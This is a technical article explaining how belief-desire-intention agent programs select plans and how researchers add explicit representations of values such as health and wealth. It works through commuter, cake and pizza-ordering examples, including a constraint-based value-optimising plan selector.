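# Value-aware belief-desire-intention agents

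## Beliefs, goals, intentions and the choices an agent program leaves open

A belief-desire-intention (BDI) agent is a computer program that separately stores its beliefs (what it treats as true), its desires or goals (the outcomes it is meant to bring about) and its intentions (what it has committed to doing). It acts by choosing among plans that a programmer has written in advance for each goal. Engineers have used such programs to manage telecommunications networks, diagnose faults on the space shuttle and model air combat. A value-aware BDI agent also has an explicit representation of values such as health, wealth or sustainability, which it uses when it chooses a plan, adopts a goal or decides whether to obey a rule.

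"Belief", "goal" and "intention" are labels for data structures in the program. A belief may be a variable, an entry in a database or a logical formula. The engineering does not depend on whether the program has a mind.

The ordinary BDI model has no separate component for values. *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents* (Agiollo and Omicini, 2025), a survey of recent work, groups goals, preferences and values together under desires. In actual programs, many preferences are implicit in the order and wording of the plans rather than represented as desires, and the programmer may not have thought of them as preferences. The case for value-aware agents starts from this observation, so it helps to know how ordinary BDI agents work and where they have to make choices.

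### From a theory of intention to an interpreter

Intention, the unusual one of the three, came from philosophy. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) argued against the common view that intending to do something is only a matter of having certain desires and beliefs. A person can reasonably want to play basketball today and to finish a paper today while knowing that there is no time for both, but it is irrational to intend both with that knowledge. Bratman traced the difference to what intentions are for. People settle on plans early so that they can coordinate what they do later, and a plan that is impossible to carry out doesn't help them do that. Bratman (1987) developed this into a book-length theory in which intentions are elements of plans that start out partial and become more detailed over time.

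People who wanted to build such an agent were drawn to intentions because intentions save work. In *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988) pointed out that weighing options takes time and that the world may change in the meantime. An agent that has already settled something has less to weigh. Once it has decided to read a certain book today, it only has to work out whether to get the book from the library or the bookstore, and it can ignore whatever conflicts with reading it. It can decide later which route to take and which credit card to use. Their design has a filter that throws out options incompatible with existing intentions, and an override that reopens the question when something important enough turns up. They used the word "plan" only for what an agent has adopted and called its stock of recipes a plan library, but programmers have since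 come to call the recipes themselves plans.

Rao and Georgeff (1995), in *BDI Agents*, propose that a program store its current choice as an intention and reconsider it only when something significant changes. A program that recomputed its best action at every step might spend its time computing, while one that never reconsidered its first choice might finish a job that had become pointless. Their main example was OASIS, an air-traffic system then on trial at Sydney airport, which ran up to seventy or eighty agents at once. Its sequencing agent worked out a landing order and kept to it, even if the wind changed, until all the aircraft had landed or the next one could no longer land at its scheduled time.

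An agent's designer decides how firmly it keeps its commitments. Rao and Georgeff described three kinds of agent. A blindly committed agent refuses any change to its beliefs or desires that conflicts with its commitments. A single-minded agent drops a commitment in response to changes in its beliefs, and an open-minded agent does so in response to changes in its beliefs or desires.

Rao and Georgeff also described the loop that such an agent runs. The program reads its queue of events, generates options, deliberates (selects some of the options), adds these to its intentions, executes an action if one is due, collects new events, and drops whatever has succeeded or become impossible. In its pure form the loop was unusable, because it required logical proofs that no procedure can compute in general. They therefore limited beliefs to plain facts about the present, without "or" or "if", drew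 options from a library of plans, and represented each intention as a stack of plans, with each sub-plan on top of the plan that had called for it. The loop specifies when the agent deliberates, but not the standard it uses to select options.

Rao (1996) turned this kind of system into AgentSpeak(L), a small programming language with an exact semantics. Jason is an interpreter for an extended version of AgentSpeak, and a good part of the research on values in BDI agents uses Jason or something similar.

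Languages in this family mostly avoid planning from scratch. Meneguzzi and de Silva (2013) explain in *Planning in BDI agents* that this is because generating new plans takes a great deal of computation, while looking one up is fast. This makes the agent less flexible, since if none of its prewritten plans works, it cannot compose another unless somebody has attached a planner to it. Values added later can therefore only affect which of the prewritten plans the agent chooses.

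### One turn of the cycle

Take an agent that stands in for a commuter in a traffic simulation. One of its plans, in Jason, might look like this:

```
+!get_to_work
   : distance(work, D) & D < 3 & not raining
   <- !pack_bag; walk_to(work).
```

Under this plan, an agent that acquires the goal of getting to work gets the bag packed and then walks, provided that work is at a distance D of less than three kilometres and the agent has no belief that it is raining. The first line names the event that triggers the plan. The second, after the colon, is the context condition, which the agent's beliefs must satisfy before the program may use the plan. The third is the body, a sequence of steps. An exclamation mark before a step makes it a sub-goal, for which the agent will need a further plan. `walk_to(work)` has no exclamation mark, so it is an action that the agent performs directly. A word that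 begins with a capital letter, such as `D`, is a variable that the program fills in from the agent's beliefs.

At eight o'clock the agent acquires the goal `get_to_work`, which is an event. (A change of belief, such as coming to believe that it is raining, would also be an event.) The interpreter searches the plan library for relevant plans, those whose first line matches the event, and finds three, for walking, driving and taking the train. It then tests their context conditions. The agent believes that work is 2.4 kilometres away, so `D` becomes 2.4. It has no belief about rain, the car is in the drive, and the trains are running as far as it knows, so all three plans pass. If it had believed it was raining, only two would have passed. If none had passed, the goal would have failed.

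Only one plan can go forward, so the interpreter picks one. Suppose it picks walking. That plan becomes an intention, and the interpreter executes its first step, the sub-goal `pack_bag`. This produces a new event, and on a later turn the interpreter looks for plans for packing bags in the same way. It puts the plan it finds on top of the stack, above the suspended walking plan.

Jason tests a plan's context condition only when it chooses the plan. If rain starts halfway to the office, the agent keeps walking unless the programmer has written another plan that reacts to rain. This is the crudest form of commitment, which takes little computation but might annoy the commuter.

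### Getting to work, and four decisions that somebody has to make

A goal-plan tree lays out an agent's options in advance. In the lecture slides *BDI programming*, Airiau draws it with "or" branches under each goal, because any one of its plans will do, and "and" branches under each plan, because all of its sub-goals must be achieved. The commuter's top goal is to get to work, and it has three plans. Walking needs a packed bag. Taking the train needs a ticket and a ride. Driving needs a trip across town and then a place to park. Parking is itself a goal with two plans, using the paid garage or using the loading bay by the office door, which is free but closed to private cars. The tree therefore contains four complete ways of getting to work. If one branch fails, for example because the trains stop, the agent can try another.

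In the basic model, an agent chooses a high-level plan without examining the detailed steps that would follow. An agent that picks the car finds out about parking when it arrives. Bratman and colleagues recommended putting off details in this way, and it lets the agent use fresh information about the garage. But the agent may also commit to a plan whose every possible outcome is worse than taking the train.

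The first decision is whether the agent should take up a goal at all, which is called goal adoption. Suppose a colleague's agent sends a message asking for a lift. Unless the programmer intervenes, Jason turns the request into a goal and starts to look for plans without checking whether giving the lift is a good use of time.

Most of the research on values has focused on plan selection, the choice between walking, driving and the train. By default, Jason takes the first plan in the file whose context condition holds. Jadex, another BDI platform, does much the same. According to the *Plans* chapter of its user guide, every plan starts with priority 0, and the program takes plans of equal priority in order of appearance. The programmer can instead build in a criterion. Ma, Liu and colleagues write in *Plan Selection for Probabilistic BDI Agents* that selection is usually based on an estimate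 of each plan's cost.

An agent may also have several intentions at once. For example, the commuter may be packing a bag while arranging a doctor's visit for a sick relative, and the platform must select which intention to run next. By default, Jason runs one step of each intention in turn, while some other platforms work through a queue. Neither method accounts for urgency. In Jason, the programmer can intervene by labelling a plan `atomic`, which, according to the documentation, stops all other intentions while that plan runs.

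A norm is an explicit rule that requires or forbids something, that an agent can break, and that usually carries a penalty, such as "No private cars in the loading bay, fine 60 euros". A locked barrier across the bay is not a norm, because the agent can't choose whether to respect it. The basic BDI model has no data structure for norms, so the programmer has two workarounds. One is to write the ban into the context condition of the loading-bay plan. The agent will then never park there, even with an injured passenger, so the rule acts as a barrier. The other is to leave the rule out. The agent then parks in the bay whenever that plan happens to come first, and its beliefs contain no record of an offence. Norm-aware languages address this by storing the rule and its penalty where the program can weigh them.

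### What is wrong with the order of the file

The defaults are fast, and anyone who reads the file can predict what the agent will do. In *No Pizza for You* (2017), which presents one of the best-known value-based plan selectors, Cranefield, Winikoff and colleagues grant that fixed orderings and built-in criteria usually work well when all of an agent's goals belong to one type of situation. OASIS fits that description. An aircraft can meet its arrival time in many ways, for instance by flying low at full speed, but Rao and Georgeff report that the aircraft agents' plans covered only the trajectories that used the least fuel. This preference seems sensible for agents that only bring aircraft in to land, but it is invisible, because the library left out the trajectories that used more fuel and so the agents never compared fuel with anything else.

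Ordering the plans for each task separately becomes a problem when one agent has many tasks that have little to do with each other. Cranefield and colleagues consider agents such as a health coach or a companion robot for an elderly person. In their example, a man who is trying to lose weight eats cake on his birthday. They argue that this is consistent, because enjoying the day and staying healthy in the long run both matter to him. But walking to the shop for the cake would be better than driving, if the shop is near enough. Health is relevant to both what he eats and how he travels, but an ordering of meal plans can't be used to order travel plans.

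A robot with forty goals and three plans for each has forty separate rankings of plans in its file. If the doctor tells the owner to exercise more, the programmer has to go through all forty to find the ones that concern exercise, then reorder those. The file doesn't help with this because it records that walking ranks above driving, but not why.

Programmers often use the context condition to express preferences instead, which can make an agent fail at a goal it could have achieved. The condition `D < 3` in the walking plan is closer to an opinion about how far one ought to have to walk than a test of whether walking is possible. If the office moves to 3.5 kilometres away, the car breaks down and the trains go on strike, the agent will have no usable plan and its goal will fail, although a healthy commuter could walk there in three quarters of an hour. Because the condition combines what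 the agent can do with what it should prefer, the program cannot handle the two separately.

A single built-in criterion, such as time or money, avoids part of this objection because it applies to every goal, so nobody has to maintain forty rankings. But the agent then makes every choice by that criterion alone. An agent that minimises time will drive to the shop for the cake and also serve whichever meal heats fastest. The builder can add health, enjoyment and the environment to the cost function, with a weight for each, but this effectively makes the agent value-aware. The builder still has to decide which items to include and whose weights to use.

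### Schwartz's circle

Many builders take their list of values from psychology, above all from Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values. Its central claim, as Cranefield and colleagues summarise it, is that people everywhere share a common set of values but prioritise them differently. Two commuters who both care about money and clean air may make opposite travel choices because they rank the two differently. These priorities are also fairly stable over a person's life. An agent program can therefore use one vocabulary for every user and does not need to relearn each user's priorities frequently.

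Schwartz arranged the values in a circle. Neighbouring values tend to motivate similar choices, and values on opposite sides conflict. The standard circle has ten values in four groups. Self-enhancement (power and achievement) lies across from self-transcendence (benevolence towards people one knows, and universalism, a concern for everyone and for nature). Conservation (security, conformity and tradition) lies across from openness to change (self-direction and stimulation). Hedonism sits on the border between openness to change and self-enhancement.

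Values that are opposed on the circle can still be pursued together. Cranefield and colleagues describe an employer who pays low wages, which is good for the employer's wealth and bad for that of the employees. But raising wages too far bankrupts the firm and benefits nobody, so someone has to balance the two interests. The balance depends on that person's own priorities, which are ordered separately from the circle. For example, someone who puts health above wealth will buy the healthy food even when it costs more.

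The theory describes people in general, and a particular choice can go against the pattern. Walking to work saves money and avoids polluting the air, so values from opposite sides of the circle recommend the same plan. Achievement and pleasure are neighbours on the circle, but they conflict for a student who is invited out the night before an exam. A program that holds the circle and its user's priorities therefore still needs an account of how each plan affects each value before it can choose between the car and the train.

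## What a value is in an agent program

Before a program can represent how plans affect a value such as health, its designers have to decide what kind of thing a value is. In *A Review of AI Agent Reasoning with Values*, Morgan and Wyner reviewed 57 papers and found that many use the word "value" without defining it. Some take its meaning for granted, and others leave the definition to later users. Among the papers that do define it, the closest to a consensus is that values are abstract principles that guide behaviour. This definition is hard to disagree with, but it also covers many goals and rules.

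Cranefield and colleagues give two properties that are easier to check. The first is generality (they call it "genericity"), meaning that a value applies in a wide range of concrete situations, as health does to eating, exercise and stress. The second is comparison, meaning that a value ranks situations, as health ranks a salad above a pizza. The freshness of a loaf allows comparison but matters only for bread, so it isn't general enough to be a value. "Be yourself" applies everywhere but lacks the second property, because it doesn't rank the salad and the pizza. A value in this sense is close to a measuring scale, although a program can rarely read it directly. For example, wealth includes more than money, but a program will probably approximate it by an account balance.

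Cranefield and colleagues don't claim that every decision is based on a value. People often just follow a norm or a long-term goal, but they may have chosen that norm or goal because of their values.

### The birthday cake

To see how values differ from related concepts, consider again the man who is losing weight, eats cake on his birthday and walks to the shop to buy it. Suppose a companion robot helps him plan the afternoon. Its program might contain any of the following.

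| Notion | Example in this case |
|---|---|
| Value | Health; enjoyment |
| Goal | Have a cake by four o'clock; weigh 80 kilos by June |
| Preference | Walk to the shop rather than drive |
| Utility | Cake and a walk 12, cake and a drive 9, no cake 7 |
| Norm | His diet club forbids cake, fine 5 euros |
| Valuing | The cake is delicious; the car is quick |

The man achieves the goal of having a cake when he comes home with one, and the robot can then drop that goal. He can't finish being healthy in the same way. This is the usual distinction between goals and values, but some goals have no end either. Morgan and Wyner describe work by Atkinson and Bench-Capon that includes maintenance goals, which are goals to keep something true that is already true. "Stay under 80 kilos" is one, and it could last for the rest of his life. A value can still distinguish between options that equally satisfy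 such a goal. If the man will weigh 79 kilos whether he walks or drives, the goal gives the robot no reason to choose either trip, but health is still a reason to choose the walk.

Cranefield and colleagues describe a value as a very abstract goal, so they don't treat the boundary between values and goals as sharp. Antunes and Coelho (1999) separate the two sharply in *Decisions Based upon Multiple Values*. Their BVG architecture (beliefs, values and goals) locates an agent's motivation in its values, which they hold can't be reduced to beliefs, goals or any combination of the two. The agent evaluates situations along several dimensions, and the consequences of its actions affect how it makes later decisions. Agiollo and Omicini's survey, by contrast, places values under desires.

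The cake case partly supports Antunes and Coelho. The robot may believe that the shop is 600 metres away and that the car is outside, and have the goal of getting a cake, but these don't determine how it should travel. A programmer could add the goal "get some exercise today" to determine this. But other situations would need other goals, and the program would have no record that they all serve health.

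A preference holds between two given options. The man prefers cake to salad today but salad to cake on most other days. These preferences contradict each other unless their conditions are stated, and even then they don't help him choose between walking and driving. The values of health and enjoyment, whose importance varies by occasion, apply to all of these choices. Morgan and Wyner similarly point out that someone may prefer apples to oranges because of the taste, in which case taste is the more important consideration. They find the literature unclear about how preferences relate to values and whether an agent's preferences should stay fixed.

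Values may explain less here than they seem to, because a long enough list of them can account for anything the man does. If he had driven, we could have attributed that to comfort. Values explain his choice only if the program had set the importance of health and comfort before he made it.

A utility is a single number that covers everything that matters about an option. With the numbers in the table, an agent that maximises utility will get the cake and walk. The number 12 doesn't show how much comes from health, so if the man's doctor gives him new advice, someone has to work out all three numbers again. Cranefield and colleagues' program stores its values separately, but it combines them into one weighted sum when it chooses, and that sum does the same job as a utility. Values therefore differ from utilities less than they seem to, though storing them separately does let a person inspect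 and change the parts.

The club's ban on cake is a norm. It divides the man's options into permitted and forbidden ones, and he can break it if he is willing to pay five euros. In *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents*, Montes, Osman and colleagues (2023) hold that norms apply to a society of agents, while values belong to individual agents. They also hold that a norm is not moral in itself and should be judged by its effects. With respect to health, then, the ban is good if it makes the club's members healthier.

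Valuings are good or bad properties of one option. The term comes from psychological research on how people explain what they do. Valuings are easy to confuse with values because people give both as reasons. For example, a man who takes the car because it is quick may still want his birthday dinner to be slow, so quickness is a valuing of that trip rather than a standard he lives by. According to Morgan and Wyner, almost all uses of the word "valuings" occur in work on BDI agents, and some papers use it to mean preferences.

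### Four ways to store a value

The simplest way to represent a value is as a label. In Atkinson and Bench-Capon's formalism, a function records whether each step from one state of the world to another promotes a value, demotes it or leaves it unchanged. Plain lists of named values are common in this literature. Of the works that Morgan and Wyner classify, 36 represent values as states or objects, and 12 use functions that take an action or a possible future state and return a number.

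In the cake case, eating the cake would have the labels "promotes enjoyment" and "demotes health", and walking would have "promotes health". These labels give the robot a reason to prefer the walk. But they don't measure how strong each effect is, so the robot can't tell whether the afternoon as a whole is good or bad for the man's health.

Cranefield and colleagues represent values with quantities instead of labels. Each value has a current level and a target, and annotations on the plans raise or lower the level. In their example of a robot that orders a meal, eating a pizza lowers health by 5 points and walking to the local pizzeria raises it by 4. Labels could not show that the walk nearly makes up for the pizza.

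Somebody has to choose these numbers, and one number can combine several judgements without showing them separately. Driving to the same pizzeria earns 7 points for sustainability, which seems high for a car journey. The figure probably includes credit for buying from a local firm rather than from the multinational, the robot's other option. If a programmer reused this driving plan for a trip to the cinema, the plan would keep its 7 points.

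For Montes and colleagues, a value gets its meaning from goals that depend on the context. Gender equality at work, for example, means equal recognition for equal work, in salary and career advancement, while at home it is better expressed as an even division of chores. They use fuzzy logic, in which a statement can be partly true, so that these goals can be met to different degrees. An agent that values economic equality might use the wealth it observes to compute the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality that is 0 when everyone has the same amount. A threshold sets how low the index must be to satisfy the agent. The threshold is lower when equality is more important to the agent, and an agent that gives equality low priority won't act even when the index is high.

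This threshold represents both how much of a value is enough and how much the value matters. Cranefield and colleagues use a target for the first and a separate number, the salience, for how much the value matters to a particular goal. With only a threshold, it is difficult to represent a man who cares a great deal about his health but would be content with a modest amount of it.

Osman (2025), in *Value-Aware Multiagent Systems*, summarises a taxonomy of values as a tree in which abstract values branch into more concrete ones. The branches end in properties that a program can check to assess the value. The tree also records how values relate to each other and how important each is. The man's health might branch into fitness, assessed by minutes of exercise, and diet, assessed by kilocalories.

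Cranefield and colleagues also use a tree, which runs from broad groups of values, such as self-enhancement, through concrete values, such as the user's health, to goals, such as serving a healthy meal. Because the tree ends in goals instead of measurements, a programmer still has to judge how healthy each meal is.

### Are labels inert?

Montes and colleagues object that earlier work on machine ethics treated values as "inert labels". A programmer attaches a word such as "fairness" to an option, but the value never becomes part of the agent's reasoning. Osman, one of Montes's co-authors, also complains in her own paper that the literature usually names values without formally specifying what they mean.

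Labels do affect what a BDI agent does, since a large enough change to the health annotations in the pizza example will make the robot order something else. The objection to labels is much stronger when it is about meaning. If somebody adds a plan for cycling to the cake shop and forgets to annotate it, an agent that relies on labels will treat cycling as having no bearing on health. Adding a level and a target doesn't help, because the level changes only by the amounts the programmer wrote down. An annotation records a judgement that the programmer once made. It is easy to use, but it doesn't cover plans the programmer never considered.

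If the program instead defines health partly as thirty minutes of exercise a day, the agent can assess the cycling plan without an annotation, provided it can predict how much exercise the trip involves. A plan in AgentSpeak lists steps but doesn't describe their effects, so somebody has to supply a model that predicts them. Montes and colleagues suggest formal analysis or simulation, but for an agent that assesses norms. Simulating a whole society would be excessive for an agent choosing how to fetch a cake.

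The objection therefore applies only partly to goals and measurable properties, but they also depend on human judgement. Somebody has to choose the Gini index over the many other measures of income inequality, such as the Palma ratio and the Theil index, which Osman mentions. She argues that the right formula depends on the context and the people concerned. A bad formula can also give badly wrong results. For example, if a programmer defines health as low body weight, catching the flu counts as promoting health because it can cause weight loss.

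Contexts cause a further difficulty, because a formula written for one context may not apply in another. Suppose an agent has one formula for gender equality at work, based on salaries, and another for the home, based on chores. If the agent is then put in charge of a sports club, neither formula will help it decide which team gets the better pitch. "Gender equality" will be only a label there, with no effect on the agent's decisions, until someone writes a third formula.

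The main advantage of formulas may be that they are easier to maintain than annotations. If the definition of health contains an error, correcting it once corrects the assessment of every plan that the definition covers, whereas a programmer has to find errors in annotations plan by plan.

There is little evidence for all this. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* is a proposal and doesn't report a running agent. Osman describes related programs that express values as equations about the state of the world. In one, researchers used a simulated taxation game to search for the norms that best promote values such as fairness and equality. This shows that a program can work with such equations, but that program chose rules for a population, while a BDI agent has to choose its next plan as it runs.

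### Osman's definition of value awareness

Montes and colleagues call an agent value-aware if it explicitly represents what its values mean in practice and can use that representation to interpret the state of the system it belongs to. Osman's later, stricter definition requires a value-aware AI system to identify and understand a human's value system, abide by it, and explain its own behaviour and that of others in terms of it.

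BDI designs mostly address how an agent abides by values that have already been identified. The pizza robot selects plans by its user's values, but it did not identify them itself, because a programmer entered the targets and annotations. Montes and colleagues also leave open where an agent's values should come from. Osman's group is trying to learn the meaning of four principles of medical ethics from doctors' judgements. This is a step towards identifying values, but it has not been built into a BDI agent.

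Cranefield and colleagues gave explanation as a main reason for using values, since a user who understands an agent's values can predict what it will do in new situations. They left the mechanism for future work. Some of the same researchers later added valuings to the BDI model so that an agent could explain its choices, but Osman still considers value-based explanation underdeveloped.

By her definition, the pizza robot isn't value-aware. A looser usage, in which an agent only needs to represent values explicitly and use them to choose, fits BDI research better, and it still excludes some programs that behave well. Morgan and Wyner describe one that models the allocation of school places and is meant to improve educational equality. It tests facts about each child, such as whether the child has a disability or has passed a grade threshold, but it doesn't represent equality itself. They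 call such systems value-aligned. The program works as long as its tests serve equality, but if they stop doing so, for instance because the town's population changes, it can't detect the problem.

### Other things to attach to a plan

Programmers can guide plan selection with annotations that don't refer to values. *Situational Preferences for BDI Plans* (Padgham and Singh, 2013) gives each plan a default score and a list of conditions that change it. In the paper's example, a plan to fly scores 5 by default, 7 if the airline has more than four stars, and −10 during a warning about volcanic ash. Taking the train scores 3, or 8 if the journey is shorter than 500 kilometres. The agent calculates the scores when it chooses a plan. Programmers therefore don't have to put preferences in the context conditions, which determine whether a plan is applicable. A short distance raises the train's score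 without ruling out the flight, so the agent can still fly if the train is full.

When several conditions hold at once, the programmer must specify how to combine them. Padgham and Singh offer a sum and a maximum, and in both cases the program ignores a condition if a more specific one also holds. For a five-star airline during an ash warning, the sum is −3, so the agent takes the train, whereas the maximum is 7, so on a long journey the agent flies despite the warning.

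These scores are comparative but not general. The train plan has a score of 8, but the program doesn't record whether that is because the train is cleaner, cheaper or more comfortable, so the agent can't apply the same consideration to choosing a meal. Padgham and Singh also point out that a score can't depend on the larger goal that the plan serves. The agent will rate a flight the same for a conference as for a holiday, unless the programmer adds a belief about which kind of trip it is.

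A value can also be part of an agent's personality. In *VEsNA-Pro*, Gatti, Casale and colleagues (2026) aim to make video-game characters behave differently even though they share one plan library. Each character has a number between −1 and 1 for each trait, such as conscientiousness, and each mood, such as suspicion. Plans have numbers on the same scale, and the character picks the plan whose numbers are most compatible with its own. Carrying out a plan can change the character's moods but not its traits.

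Gatti and colleagues illustrate this with Alice, whose conscientiousness is −0.4. She is behind on a deadline and receives an invitation to a party. The plan to go has a conscientiousness of −1, and the plan to switch on her laptop has 0.05. Which plan suits her better depends on how compatibility is calculated. If it means numerical closeness, the laptop plan scores higher, 0.775 to 0.7. If it means the product of the two numbers, rescaled to run from 0 to 1, the party plan scores higher, 0.7 to 0.49.

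A trait works differently from a value, even though both are numbers attached to plans. A character with a conscientiousness of −1 seeks out careless plans, but an agent that gives no weight to health ignores health when choosing food rather than seeking out unhealthy food. People also act against their character for their values. A lazy man may walk to the cake shop because he cares about his health, but an agent that chooses plans to fit a lazy trait would take the car.

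Gatti and colleagues tested whether people could recognise the personalities by having 93 participants each judge the two characters in one of four conversations. The average ratings pointed in the intended direction for extraversion and neuroticism in seven of the eight profiles, but for openness in only one. These results are encouraging for a game designer, but the researchers didn't examine whether the characters made good decisions.

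The concept closest to a value is the softgoal. Nunes and Luck (2014), in *Softgoal-based Plan Selection in Model-driven BDI Agents*, define a softgoal as a broad objective that no plan fully achieves but that actions satisfy to varying degrees. They note that decision-making researchers call the same thing a value. Their example is Bob, a researcher who needs money to attend a conference and can apply to a national agency, ask his department or use his own project funds. His softgoals are to minimise time, minimise work and save money.

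Each plan makes a contribution between 0 and 1 to each softgoal, and the contribution may be uncertain. The department usually answers within a day, which has a probability of 90% and contributes 1 to minimising time. Otherwise it may take up to three weeks, which contributes 0.6. The expected contribution is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.96. The agent then calculates a utility for each plan *p*:

$$U(p) = \sum_{s} w(s) \times E(p, s)$$

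Here *w(s)* is the weight of softgoal *s*, *E(p, s)* is plan *p*'s expected contribution to it, and the weights add up to 1. If Bob is in a hurry and gives time a weight of 0.6, work 0.1 and money 0.3, the department's speed adds 0.6 × 0.96 = 0.576 to that plan's utility. The agent adds the weighted contributions for work and money, does the same for the other two plans and picks the plan with the highest total.

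Softgoals have both of the properties that Cranefield and colleagues require of values. Saving money, for example, applies to trips, meals and much else, and it ranks the options. Softgoals differ from values partly in content, since avoiding paperwork isn't one of Schwartz's ten values and few people would call it a moral matter. Bob's weights also change from one conference to the next, while Cranefield and colleagues rely on a person's values staying much the same for life. A softgoal also has no current level. Saving money matters just as much after Bob wins a large grant as it did when he was broke, unless someone changes its weight, whereas a value with a target becomes less urgent as the shortfall shrinks.

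## Choosing the plan that best serves several values

If a program stores how far each value falls short of its target, it can use those shortfalls to choose between plans. Cranefield and colleagues designed the plan selector behind the pizza example this way, and some of them built later work on it. In their scenario, a much simplified care robot has to provide a meal for an elderly person. It can get a pizza from a local firm within walking distance, get a cheaper but less sustainable one from a multinational, prepare a frozen meal, or make toast.

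The robot's main value, supporting the user, is at the top of its value tree. The next level has three of Schwartz's groups (self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence), and the level below that has four concrete values: following the user's decision, health, wealth and sustainability. The robot's calculations use only the four concrete values. The first appears there as "desire", meaning how far the user gets what he or she wants.

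### How a shortfall becomes a priority

Each value *v* has a target *T(v)* and a current state *S(v)*, measured on the same scale. For simplicity, the target stays the same for the agent's whole life. For example, a user who has had no coffee for a long time has a low state for hedonism, which makes a cup of coffee more urgent.

The state of a value decays, so a value that nothing promotes slowly becomes less satisfied. Cranefield and colleagues apply the same decay function to every concrete value but don't say how fast it works. A broader value in the tree decays only if all the values under it do. A single function seems too simple, since savings don't disappear as quickly as the pleasure of a good dinner.

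For each goal *g*, the programmer also supplies the salience *sal(v, g)* of each value. The agent multiplies the salience by a function of the shortfall to get the value's current importance, and it picks the plan that makes the sum of these importances as small as possible:

$$\sum_{v \in V} \mathrm{sal}(v,g) \times \left(\max\{T(v) - S(v),\ 0\}\right)^2$$

*V* is the set of values. For the sum to differ between plans, *S(v)* has to be the state the plan would lead to, which is the present state plus the changes listed in the plan's annotations.

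Because the formula squares each shortfall, raising a value by one point reduces the sum more when that value is far below its target. If the target is 100, raising a value from 20 to 30 reduces its squared shortfall by 1,500 (from 6,400 to 4,900), while raising it from 80 to 90 reduces it by only 300 (from 400 to 100). Without the squaring, both improvements would count as 10. An agent that minimises this sum therefore tends to raise whichever value is furthest below its target, although it will still neglect that value if a plan raises the others enough.

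Squaring also makes a value's importance change quickly. Suppose health is 10 points short of its target and decays by 5 points a day. After two days it is 20 points short, and its importance has risen from 100 to 400 with no change in salience. A healthy meal that adds 10 points brings the importance back to 100. The user's targets and saliences, which represent lasting priorities, stay the same, so the design can keep values stable while what the user wants changes from day to day.

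Because of the "max" in the formula, a value above its target contributes nothing. A surplus of wealth can't compensate for poor health, and the agent can spend the surplus freely until wealth drops to its target. Wealth can therefore be very salient but have no effect on a decision, because the user already has enough money.

Schwartz's circle has a smaller role than one might expect. Cranefield and colleagues stipulate that conflicting values can't both be important at the same time, but their formula doesn't enforce this rule. They expect the designer to choose annotations and saliences that respect it. One of their own test situations gives wealth and sustainability equal importance, although the two are on opposite sides of the circle.

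### Adding up a meal

The robot has a single plan for its goal of feeding the user, with three sub-goals: choosing a meal, preparing it and eating it. Annotations in the goal-plan tree give each step's effect on the four values. Choosing the frozen meal adds 10 to desire, preparing it subtracts 7 from wealth and adds 15 to sustainability, and eating it adds 10 to health. The other meals work the same way, and the totals are as follows.

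| Meal | Desire | Health | Wealth | Sustainability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local pizza | +20 | −3 | −20 | +8.5 |
| Cheap pizza | +20 | −5 | −10 | −5 |
| Frozen meal | +10 | +10 | −7 | +15 |
| Toast | +5 | −10 | −1 | +20 |

No option is best on everything. The two pizzas tie for first on desire, the frozen meal is best on health, and toast is best on wealth and sustainability but bad for health because it is an inadequate meal.

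The fractions in the first row come from averaging over the weather. Fetching the local pizza on foot adds 4 to health and 10 to sustainability, while fetching it by car adds 7 to sustainability and nothing to health. Walking requires good weather, but the robot has to choose the meal before it checks the weather, and it treats good and bad weather as equally likely. The program therefore copies this part of the tree for each kind of weather and averages the changes it finds in the two copies. Eating the pizza lowers health by 5 and the possible walk adds an average of 2, which gives −3. Sustainability rises by (10 + 7) / 2 = 8.5. Once the robot has chosen local pizza and checked the weather, the program optimises the remaining steps again, so the final plan includes walking only if the weather is good.

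The flaw in this treatment of uncertainty is that the program averages the possible changes before it squares the shortfall. Suppose a value is 40 points short and a risky plan is equally likely to add 30 points or remove 30. The average change is zero, so the program rates the plan at 40² = 1,600, the same as a plan with no effect on that value. But the risky plan will leave a shortfall of either 10 or 70, and the average of their squares is 2,500. Squaring penalises large shortfalls heavily, but averaging first leaves the risk of one out of the calculation. In the pizza example this makes a difference of only about six points in several thousand, but a robot that handled medication would need to square the possible shortfalls before averaging them.

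### Why the robot has to settle the whole meal at once

A basic BDI agent picks a plan for each sub-goal only on reaching it. A robot that worked this way would first compare the options for choosing a meal, where the annotations cover only desire, with 20 points for either pizza, 10 for the frozen meal and 5 for toast. It would choose pizza whenever desire was more than 10 points below its target, however poor or unhealthy the user was, because the effects on money and health appear only in the later steps. It would also have no reason to favour one pizza firm over the other, because the annotations that distinguish them come after this choice.

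Optimising each sub-goal separately but in advance would be even worse. The robot could choose pizza for its 20 points of desire, prepare toast for its low cost and have the user eat the frozen meal for its 10 points of health. Together these would change the values by (20, 10, −1, 20), which is at least as good as every real meal on every value, but the plan is impossible because the user can only eat what somebody has prepared.

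The program therefore has to represent how one choice restricts another. Cranefield and colleagues give this as their reason for using constraints, which are conditions that any acceptable answer must satisfy. They translate the goal-plan tree into constraints, whereas earlier methods for handling preferences in BDI agents did not use them.

Each node of the tree has a variable holding four numbers, the changes it makes to desire, health, wealth and sustainability. A plan's numbers are the sums of its sub-goals' numbers, since the agent has to carry out every sub-goal. A goal has a switch for each of its plans, set to 0 or 1, and exactly one switch must be 1. The goal takes its numbers from the plan whose switch is 1, and that plan's context condition must hold.

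Two further variables, `food` and `provider`, connect the branches. The codes for `food` are 1 for pizza, 2 for frozen food and 3 for toast, and those for `provider` are 1 for the multinational, 2 for the local firm and 3 for the user's home. If the switch for the frozen meal is on, `food` must equal 2 and `provider` must equal 3. The plans for preparing and eating other foods require other codes, so their switches must be off. A general-purpose constraint solver then looks for the combination of switch settings that satisfies all the conditions and gives the smallest sum of squared shortfalls.

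A programmer can also annotate a node higher up the tree, for instance by assigning a single set of numbers to preparing the frozen meal. The solver then uses those numbers and ignores everything beneath the node. This is convenient when the details hardly matter, but for that part of the tree the agent will again commit to a plan without comparing the ways of carrying it out.

### Fitting the choice into Jason

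A programmer turns on this reasoning by writing `VBR(G)`, short for value-based reasoning, in place of the ordinary sub-goal `!G`. The construct is inspired by CANPLAN, a BDI language with a command that looks ahead through a plan's steps to find a course of action that will work. `VBR(G)` is for cases where several would work and the agent needs a reason to prefer one.

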